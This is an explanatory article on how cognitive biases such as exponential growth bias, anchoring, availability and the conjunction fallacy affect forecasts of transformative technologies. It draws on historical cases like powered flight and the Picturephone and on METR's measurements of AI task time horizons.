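# Cognitive biases and historical analogies in judging transformative technologies

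## What it means to misjudge a technology

A transformative technology changes how much an economy produces, or how people live, on the scale of steam power or electricity. Governments, firms and households have to make decisions about such technologies long before anyone can see their full effects, so they rely on forecasts, many of which have turned out badly wrong. Two bodies of research bear on why. Psychologists study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment that many people make in the same direction. Economists and historians study what earlier technologies such as the railways and electricity did, and how long they took to do it. Both kinds of research can now be applied to artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) wrote that nobody knows how AI will affect the economy, and that many people, himself included,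 are looking to history for guidance. He also called the exercise "somewhat odd", since a radically new technology by definition has no past record to consult.

### Pace, scale and timing

A forecast can be wrong about the pace of technical progress (what a technology will be able to do, and by when), the scale of the technology's eventual effect, or the timing of that effect once the technology works. People often fail to distinguish these errors, so an example of each is useful.

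Powered flight is the standard example of misjudging how soon a technology will arrive. On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's piloted aircraft fell into the Potomac River on launch, the *New York Times* published an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its writer supposed that mathematicians and mechanics, working continuously, might produce a machine that really flew in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers did it 69 days later. The title of *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), published by the aviation enthusiasts' association EAA, gives the size of the error, measured from the one-million-year estimate. The world-renowned astronomer Simon Newcomb was also wrong about flight. He claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. A writer recalled this claim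 with some relish a few years later in Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*.

One famous prediction about nuclear power was mistaken about scale. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors later supplied electricity commercially, but utilities still meter it. Some of Strauss's defenders hold that he meant fusion, then the subject of a secret research programme. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed the evidence for the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support them. A few days after the speech, reporters on the radio asked Strauss about "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. The president of one utility, Cleveland Electric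 Illuminating, called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. By that reasoning, even a reactor that worked as its designers hoped and used free fuel would hardly lower the bill.

AT&T was right that people would want video calls, but it expected them to catch on too soon. The dominant American telephone company exhibited its Picturephone, a video telephone, at the 1964 World's Fair and launched an improved version for homes and offices in 1970. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Hackaday's *Where Are Our Video Phones* (2022) puts the actual number in 1975 in the hundreds. The 1970 set needed an amplifier every mile and three pairs of wires to the exchange, where an ordinary call needed one pair, and this must have raised its price. In 1992 AT&T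 tried again with a colour model that worked over a single telephone line but had a poor picture. Digital Trends dates its withdrawal to 1995. Video calling is now widespread, and a Carnegie Mellon University researcher, looking back after fifty years, credited the Picturephone with helping to show what was possible, even though it failed commercially.

The Picturephone also shows how hard it is to tell a mistake about scale from a mistake about timing while events are still under way. In 1975, when the service had a few hundred subscribers, the obvious conclusion was that people did not want to see each other on the telephone. It became clear only later that the officials had been roughly right about the demand but wrong about the date by decades. Anyone judging a technology that works but has not yet changed much faces the same ambiguity.

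### What makes an error a bias

None of these stories proves that a cognitive bias was involved. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few rules of thumb, which are generally useful but sometimes produce "severe and systematic errors". They compared this to how people judge distance partly by sharpness, so that clearer objects seem nearer. That rule has some validity, but people tend to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in clear air.

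The same rule leads people to guess too far on one day and too near on another, so someone who knows the rule and the weather can predict the direction of the error before anyone measures the distance. Any claim of bias must likewise specify the conditions and predict the direction of the error before the outcome is known. The claim that people misjudge new technologies fails this test because it is compatible with any outcome. An experimenter can test the more specific claim that people who see the early values of a quantity that grows by a fixed percentage will guess its later values too low. Lists of famous failed predictions are weak evidence of bias because compilers choose predictions they already know were wrong. They include the 1903 editorial but leave out editorials that correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines.

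Supplying a missing fact should help an ignorant forecaster, but a biased one may already have the fact and not use it. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The starting odds on an engineer were therefore 7 to 3 or 3 to 7, and since the same sketch should shift both by the same factor, the final odds should have differed by a ratio of (7/3)², or about 5.4. The two sets of subjects gave essentially the same answers. Without a sketch, they correctly said 0.7 and 0.3, so they knew how to use the group's proportions. But when given a sketch written to be useless (a man of 30, married, able, well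 liked by his colleagues), they ignored those proportions and said 0.5 in both versions. Training does not reliably prevent bias either, since experienced research psychologists put too much faith in results from small samples.

An incentive to exaggerate is harder to separate from bias, because it also skews forecasts in a predictable direction. The difference is whether the forecaster privately believes the forecast and acts on it. AT&T spent some $500 million on the Picturephone and, according to NYU's archive exhibit *The PicturePhone*, was surprised when it failed, which suggests sincere error. The nuclear case is less clear. Arjun Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, saw self-deception shading into deliberate deception, and noted that by 1954 several government and corporate studies had reached the opposite conclusion to Strauss's. Wellock gives a milder account, in which the Commission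 and the industry made sober estimates of their own and Strauss told his audience that he was speaking for himself. Both agree that better estimates existed at the time. But Strauss may well have believed what he said. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect, which would be odd if he were simply promoting everything atomic.

Bad luck can also make a sound forecast look wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance and sees it happen has not necessarily made a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, made up of specialists in various fields and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that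 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

One surprise of that size could be chance, but AI systems also scored higher than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters had given those results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. General progress in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists'. The results still suggest that the forecasts were too low, but they don't show which habit of mind, if any, was the cause.

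### Two ways to forecast

Forecasters who want something firmer than intuition mostly either extend a measured trend or reason from past cases.

To extend a trend, a forecaster measures some quantity over several years, fits a line or curve to it and continues it. The obvious danger is choosing the wrong curve. Suppose a quantity goes from 10 to 20 to 40 in successive years. A forecaster who expects it to grow by 20 a year will predict 100 three years later, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 320. A trend can also stop, and the quantity that is easy to measure may not be the one that matters. For example, cheap nuclear fuel doesn't necessarily mean a low household electricity bill.

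Trends are hard to beat over short periods. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median showed no advantage over trend extrapolation either. A good short-run record may also be weak evidence of good long-run judgment. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about risks to humanity by 2100.

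Reasoning from past cases requires a reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes serve as a base rate for the new one. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were given theirs, a group of 100 professionals, 70 of them engineers. With a new technology, the forecaster has to choose the class, and may choose cases that resemble the new one only on the surface, too few cases, or just the ones that come to mind. The writer of the 1903 editorial, for example, supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, and used that comparison to reach figures for a machine that were a thousand times larger. But evolution has no designer who can look at a failed wing and build a different one the next month, as the Wrights could.

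Better-chosen cases can still lead to different forecasts. Krugman notes that several observers of AI rely heavily on electrification, which took a long time to produce large gains. He thinks it is a good choice because it helped economists understand the delayed gains from computers. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who starts from electrification will expect a large gain after a delay, while one who starts from the computer boom might expect the gain to fade after a decade or so. The problem of choosing which past cases to use is known as the reference class problem.

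### General-purpose technology and total factor productivity

Economists who compare AI with steam or electricity usually rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions among its users. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995. The examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, as well as the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, so the category is not limited to machines. The third condition is important because it excludes advances such as a new kind of power station, which delivers the same current as the old kind and so gives its customers nothing new to invent. Electricity itself meets the condition because it gave its users motors, lamps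 and radios to design. Economists often recognise a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, because at first it can look narrow and specialised. Ali Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, already places AI in the category, but that classification alone is not enough to predict how much AI will add to output, or when.

Economists usually use productivity to measure what a technology has added. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machines and buildings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the difference with three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people with hand tools. Bob and Carlos each employ two people and use an excavator that costs as much as eight more employees.

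| Firm | Workers | Excavator, in workers' cost | Miles dug per day | Miles per worker | Miles per unit of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Carlos | 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Bob's workers are five times as productive as Alice's, but his total factor productivity is the same as hers because his machine costs as much as the labour it replaces. Carlos produces 50% more than Bob from the same inputs, perhaps through better scheduling or more skilled operators.

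For a whole economy, statisticians work with growth rates. In the version that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook sets out, following the economist Robert Solow,

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A}=\frac{\Delta Q}{Q}-w_K\frac{\Delta K}{K}-w_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

where *A* is total factor productivity, *Q* output, *K* capital and *L* labour, and the weights $w_K$ and $w_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Take weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and suppose that output grows by 4% in a year, capital by 5% and labour by 1%. The growth of inputs accounts for 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 points, and total factor productivity has grown by the remaining 1.4%.

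Total factor productivity is the growth in output that growth in measured inputs doesn't explain. It includes the effects of new technology, along with better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from one use to another. It can also miss a technology. Bob's excavator is a real invention that transformed digging, but it has no effect on this measure. A historian who attributes a rise in total factor productivity to steam or electricity, or takes a flat stretch as proof that a technology did little, has to argue the point separately.

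### Which way to correct

Each bias alone skews expectations in one direction. Underestimating exponential growth makes people expect too little, while a vivid success or a well-known film may make them expect too much. But a forecaster can be subject to several biases at once, in unknown proportions, and may have already adjusted for them.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters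 in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. If everyone had been warned in 2022 that people underestimate technical change and had predicted faster progress as a result, their forecasts would have been better on AI and worse on climate technology. A forecaster who can name a bias therefore still doesn't know which way to correct. Someone who doubts a forecast about AI has to find out which error is larger in that case and what evidence could show it.

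## Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is one error that would make people expect too little of a new technology. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage each period, so each increase is larger than the last. People with the bias underestimate later values because they treat this growth as closer to linear, where the quantity rises by the same amount each period.

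A popular illustration is a penny that doubles 64 times. A billion dollars intuitively seems the better choice, but the penny is worth more than that after 37 doublings, and after 64 it has become 2<sup>64</sup> cents, or about $184 quadrillion (184 followed by 15 zeros). The University of Kansas news article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* gives the figure as $184 billion, which is a million times too small and roughly what 44 doublings would produce. The article describes experiments by Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner, who found that people underestimate AI partly because of exponential growth bias.

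### Definition and measurement

The economists Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe a person's grasp of compounding with one number, α, which runs from 0 (fully linear) to 1 (correct). Someone with accuracy α who invests one dollar at an interest rate *i* for *T* periods expects to end up with

$$p=(1+\alpha i)^T+(1-\alpha)\,iT$$

The first term is money that compounds, but at the reduced rate αi. The second is interest that the person adds on without letting it earn anything more, as if it sat under a mattress. With α at 1 the second term vanishes and the formula is ordinary compound interest. With α at 0 it reduces to 1 + iT, which is a straight line. For $100 at 10% a period, the formula gives these expectations:

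| Accuracy α | After 1 period | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | $110 | $673 | $4,526 |
| 0.6 | $110 | $401 | $1,189 |
| 0 (linear) | $110 | $300 | $500 |

Everyone gets the first period right, because no interest has compounded yet. The error then grows with time. A person with an α of 0.6 expects 60% of the true value after 20 periods and 26% after 40.

The median α in Levy and Tasoff's own experiment was 0.6. They put ten questions to 569 members of a nationally representative American panel and paid them for accuracy. Participants had a week, could work anywhere and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Many evidently did, since the exact answer was the most common response. Even so, about a third of participants had an α of 0, and 96% had an α below 1. They also answered questions on which the same neglect of compounding should push answers up.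 The median answer to those was correct, but the average was too high, which a general habit of guessing low would not produce.

### From pollution-era psychology to the pandemic

Levy and Tasoff credit the first published experiment to the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria, in 1975. Participants saw the early values of a fast-growing series and had to estimate its value for 1979. Ninety per cent gave less than half the correct figure. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people in these experiments typically behaved as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size.

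For example, each value in the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is about 2.7 times the last, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. Someone who makes this error, using a fifth of the true exponent, would expect growth of only 22% a step and predict about 400. Even adding the last increase, 93, five more times would give a higher figure, 613. Participants in this earlier study had to work out the growth rate themselves, whereas Levy and Tasoff stated it, which may be why the earlier errors look so much worse.

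Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of an exponential series did not improve their extrapolations. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that errors were much smaller when the series was inverted so that the numbers fell instead of rising, as they would if one gave land per person instead of people per unit of land. Even then, only about a quarter of the participants who worked from numbers extrapolated correctly.

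This error had consequences during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. In two further experiments, some participants were given extra arithmetical steps to help them. According to *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a replication with students, those participants made smaller errors and were more willing to support social distancing.

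People's estimates depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described an outbreak of 974 cases and asked participants how many there would be 30 days later. One group read the daily growth rate and the other read the doubling time, which conveys nearly the same information.

| Information | Correct answer | Median answer | Share biased |
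|---|---|---|---|
| 9% growth a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants forecast how many cases a country would have after 30 days. When growth was given as 26% a day, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 67. When the same growth was given as a doubling time of three days, the median was too low by a factor of four. Doubling a number ten times is easier than raising 1.26 to the power of 30, which few people can do. The participants also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. The median answer was 8,600, and the correct answer was 986,330. Most people's answers to this kind of question were smaller than the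 difference between their own forecasts for the two growth rates, so exponential growth bias alone can't explain the errors.

Evidence from household finance covers real decisions, but it is harder to interpret. Stango and Zinman (2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people to estimate the interest rate on a loan from its repayments. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary, 98% of respondents underestimated the rate, and those with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, lower savings rates and less wealth. Levy and Tasoff consider this a rough measure of the bias because it relies on a single unpaid question that requires several steps of arithmetic. Using their own measure, they found that moving from α = 0 (treating growth as linear) to α = 1 (perceiving it correctly) was associated with 55–90% more savings, after controlling for income, education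 and age. In both studies, some other trait, such as an interest in money matters, could improve both the answers and the savings.

In Levy and Tasoff's sample, α had no correlation with education. They also gave 185 of their participants a graph of how $100 would grow, which had no effect on the answers, but these participants still had to read a number off the graph. On a logarithmic chart, each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so constant-percentage growth becomes a straight line, which people extend well. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found their linear extrapolations precise and largely unbiased. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people read charts of an epidemic, and their predictions were far too low on ordinary axes and much closer on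 logarithmic ones. But a reader who overlooks the axis may mistake a straight line on a logarithmic chart for slow, steady growth. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that either scale can badly mislead people in the wrong context.

### An example from AI

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the series that people most often cite as exponential growth in AI. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits the curve

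$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for a task and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of a task and not how long the AI works on it.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Suppose a forecaster had only those two values and wanted to predict the best model's horizon nine months later. A straight line through them rises by 2.4 minutes a month. The forecaster could instead have used an exponential through the same two points, which doubles about every 174 days, or the doubling time of roughly seven months that METR published in March 2025 in *Measuring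 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

| Basis of the forecast for November 2025 | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the two earlier models | 82 |
| Seven-month doubling from February 2025 | 146 |
| Exponential through the two earlier models | 178 |
| METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (interval 170 to 729) |

The linear forecast was too low by a factor of four. METR later found a mistake in its statistical model, a penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow and so overestimated the strongest models' time horizons. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes, still three times the linear forecast.

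Both exponential forecasts were also too low, by about half, because the growth rate had risen. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Even a forecaster with perfect intuition for compounding would therefore have underestimated Opus 4.5, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming exponential growth bias when AI forecasts turn out too low. The example shows the error a fully linear forecaster would have made, but the forecasters who were actually wrong may have understood compounding and expected the trend to slow down.

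### Growth that bends

Expecting a slowdown is not in itself a bias. Schonger and Sele's outbreak grows by 26% a day and reaches a million cases after 30 days. At that rate, it would pass ten billion cases by day 70, more than the world's population. They acknowledge in a footnote that most such growth has some limit, and that an S-shaped logistic curve may fit the long run better. Whether a low guess is an error therefore depends on how far ahead one is looking.

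The classic experiments have a version of the same problem. The sequence 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 doesn't have to continue growing by a factor of about 2.7. A fourth-degree polynomial fits all five values exactly and gives about 4,350 five steps later, where the exponential gives 22,000. A participant who used that polynomial would have been counted as badly biased. Studies can avoid this problem by stating the growth rate, as Levy and Tasoff's did, but technology forecasters have to estimate the rate and can't be sure it will last.

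An S-curve is especially hard to tell from an exponential, because in its early part it practically is one. A logistic curve that starts at 1, initially doubles each period and levels off at a ceiling *K* follows

$$y(t)=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,2^{-t}}$$

Here are two such curves beside a true exponential:

| Period | Exponential | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
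| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

After five periods the values differ by at most 3%, but after fifteen the largest is 34 times the smallest. The exponential is always 1 + (2<sup>t</sup> − 1)/*K* times the logistic value, so it is twice as large only once the S-curve has reached about half its ceiling. METR (2026) noted in January that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Many measurements together can detect a smaller departure from exponential growth than one can, but a series this noisy could still get a long way towards its ceiling before anyone was sure that growth was slowing.

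METR fits an exponential to its data, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for rejecting a logistic curve. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, and when a logistic curve is fitted only to the early part of the growth, a small change in the data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. Both reasons are fair, but the second also means that early data can't rule out a ceiling. Extending the exponential requires a judgment about what drives the growth, which the fit can't provide.

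Epidemics grow by a well-understood mechanism, in which each infected person infects others until too few people are left to infect. The popular essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares AI with the early weeks of COVID-19 and observes that a quantity that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. It concedes that continued exponential growth is less certain for AI than it was for the virus. AI's closest equivalent to contagion is that AI systems help build their successors. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores on an index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and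 saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. This is better evidence against an early slowdown than a fitted curve, because it concerns a mechanism behind the growth, though it covers only one company over one year.

The exponential may also be real but describe something narrower than AI progress in general. METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its use of AI in research. It found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. A few months at one company can't establish a trend, but messy everyday work is closer to what most people want to forecast than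 tasks a computer can mark automatically.

### When the measuring stick runs out

By 2026 METR's tests were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Small choices therefore changed the results considerably. When METR left out the tasks whose details were public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. In May METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

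The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A constant error would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on its harder tasks.

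METR extended its tests in November 2026 with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In the title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when the work needed judgment. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

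Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks AI already does passably, but that it misses the tasks AI can't yet do at all, because a run of zero scores gives no trend to extend. He expected most of the future economic gains to come from those tasks. In support, he reproduced a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng set out what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics.

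Erdil finds the same omission in an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 predicted that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of tasks that language models could affect, assumed that automating 23% of them would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of around 15%. Multiplying these three figures gives 0.7%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for language models somewhat better than those available at the time, but he objects that Acemoglu treats the set of tasks within AI's reach as nearly fixed for a decade.

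For tasks beyond that reach, Erdil would reason from the human brain, which proves that a learning system of its size can do them. He thinks AI lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding one might take anything up to 10<sup>45</sup> computer operations, a physical limit on what evolution could have used, and that researchers have so far used at most about 10<sup>30</sup>. If each of the fifteen powers of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of them and gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that other considerations should raise it again. The record of missed capabilities supports his criticism of extrapolation, but the 20% depends almost entirely on how he spreads the probability. If he had spread it evenly over thirty powers of ten, the same calculation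 would have given 10%.

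## Judging from vivid examples and from fiction

Erdil reasoned from the human brain because there is no trend to extrapolate for the abilities AI lacks. People judging the chance of an unprecedented event usually start from something easier to picture. For AI, that is often a film, and psychologists have studied three errors that might result.

### Three errors after one film

Suppose a woman watches a film in which a military computer launches nuclear missiles. A friend then asks her how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century.

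Availability means judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who gives a high estimate of the risk of war because she can still picture missiles rising is relying on availability.

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting value or picture, even an irrelevant one. If a character in the film put the odds at 70% and a friend asks the viewer whether the true figure is higher or lower, she may lower it only to 40%, though without the film she would have said 10%. She can also anchor on a picture, imagining a more modern computer but keeping the missiles, and so never consider a catastrophe without a war.

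The conjunction fallacy means rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Someone commits it if they give a 10% chance to "AI kills millions of people by starting a nuclear war" and 5% to "AI kills millions of people". Every case of the first is also a case of the second, so the first can't be more likely.

The conjunction fallacy is the easiest of these errors to prove, because her two answers contradict each other whatever the true probability is. To show that availability or anchoring misled her, a psychologist needs to know the right answer or compare her answers with those of people who didn't see the film. The errors can also share a cause. A war started by a computer is easier to picture than an unspecified catastrophe, which may be why it seems likelier.

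### The original experiments

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 listeners tried to write down the names. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others, which confirms that the famous names came to mind more easily.

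A better-known experiment in the same paper is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it easier to think of words by their first letter. But only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, so someone who knew that most consonants are more common in first place could have got all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

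Availability is often a sensible guide. In another of the 1973 experiments, people had seven seconds to guess how many examples of a category, such as flowers, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guesses correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers people actually listed. People know how easily things come to mind, and common things usually come to mind more easily. Availability misleads them when something is memorable for a reason other than being common.

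In the 1974 study, Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The number was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

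People can also anchor on their own unfinished arithmetic. When high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, the median answer was 2,250. When the same numbers were in the opposite order, it was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have worked out the first few steps and then adjusted upwards far too little. People make a similar mistake with exponential growth.

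For the conjunction experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that they would suspend relations and that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also used similar pairs of questions about oil with the forecasters and about a flood with 245 students.

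| Event in 1983 | Average estimate, alone | Added cause | Average estimate, with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| North American flood drowns over 1,000 | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The forecasters rated the suspension and invasion together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

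Because each person saw only one version, the result has a more charitable explanation. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland could reasonably raise the chance of a diplomatic break once reminded of it. In that case, the first group would have failed to imagine one way the break could happen, but nobody would have made a logical error.

Other experiments in the paper are harder to explain in this way, because the same people judged both possibilities. In one, 147 students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second. In another, students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence it contained, even though the shorter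 one would come up whenever the longer one did.

In the health survey problem, only 25% of students made the error when they had to estimate how many of 100 men fell into each group, instead of what percentage. The rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman noted that they designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

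### What later studies found

Anchoring has held up well in studies where people explicitly compare their answer with a given number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average answer from people who saw a high number would be higher than about 80% of the answers from people who saw a low one. The effect remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, but it varied a great deal between studies.

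Anchoring has held up less well for numbers that merely happen to be nearby. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) accepts that learning the price of the world's most expensive car can raise people's estimates for a BMW, but rejects the more controversial claim that an unrelated number seen in passing does the same. It notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached this conclusion in 2020. The larger meta-analysis also found a smaller effect, or none, for such numbers. Anchoring seems to affect prices less than early studies reported, too. *Anchoring in Economics* combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate effect.

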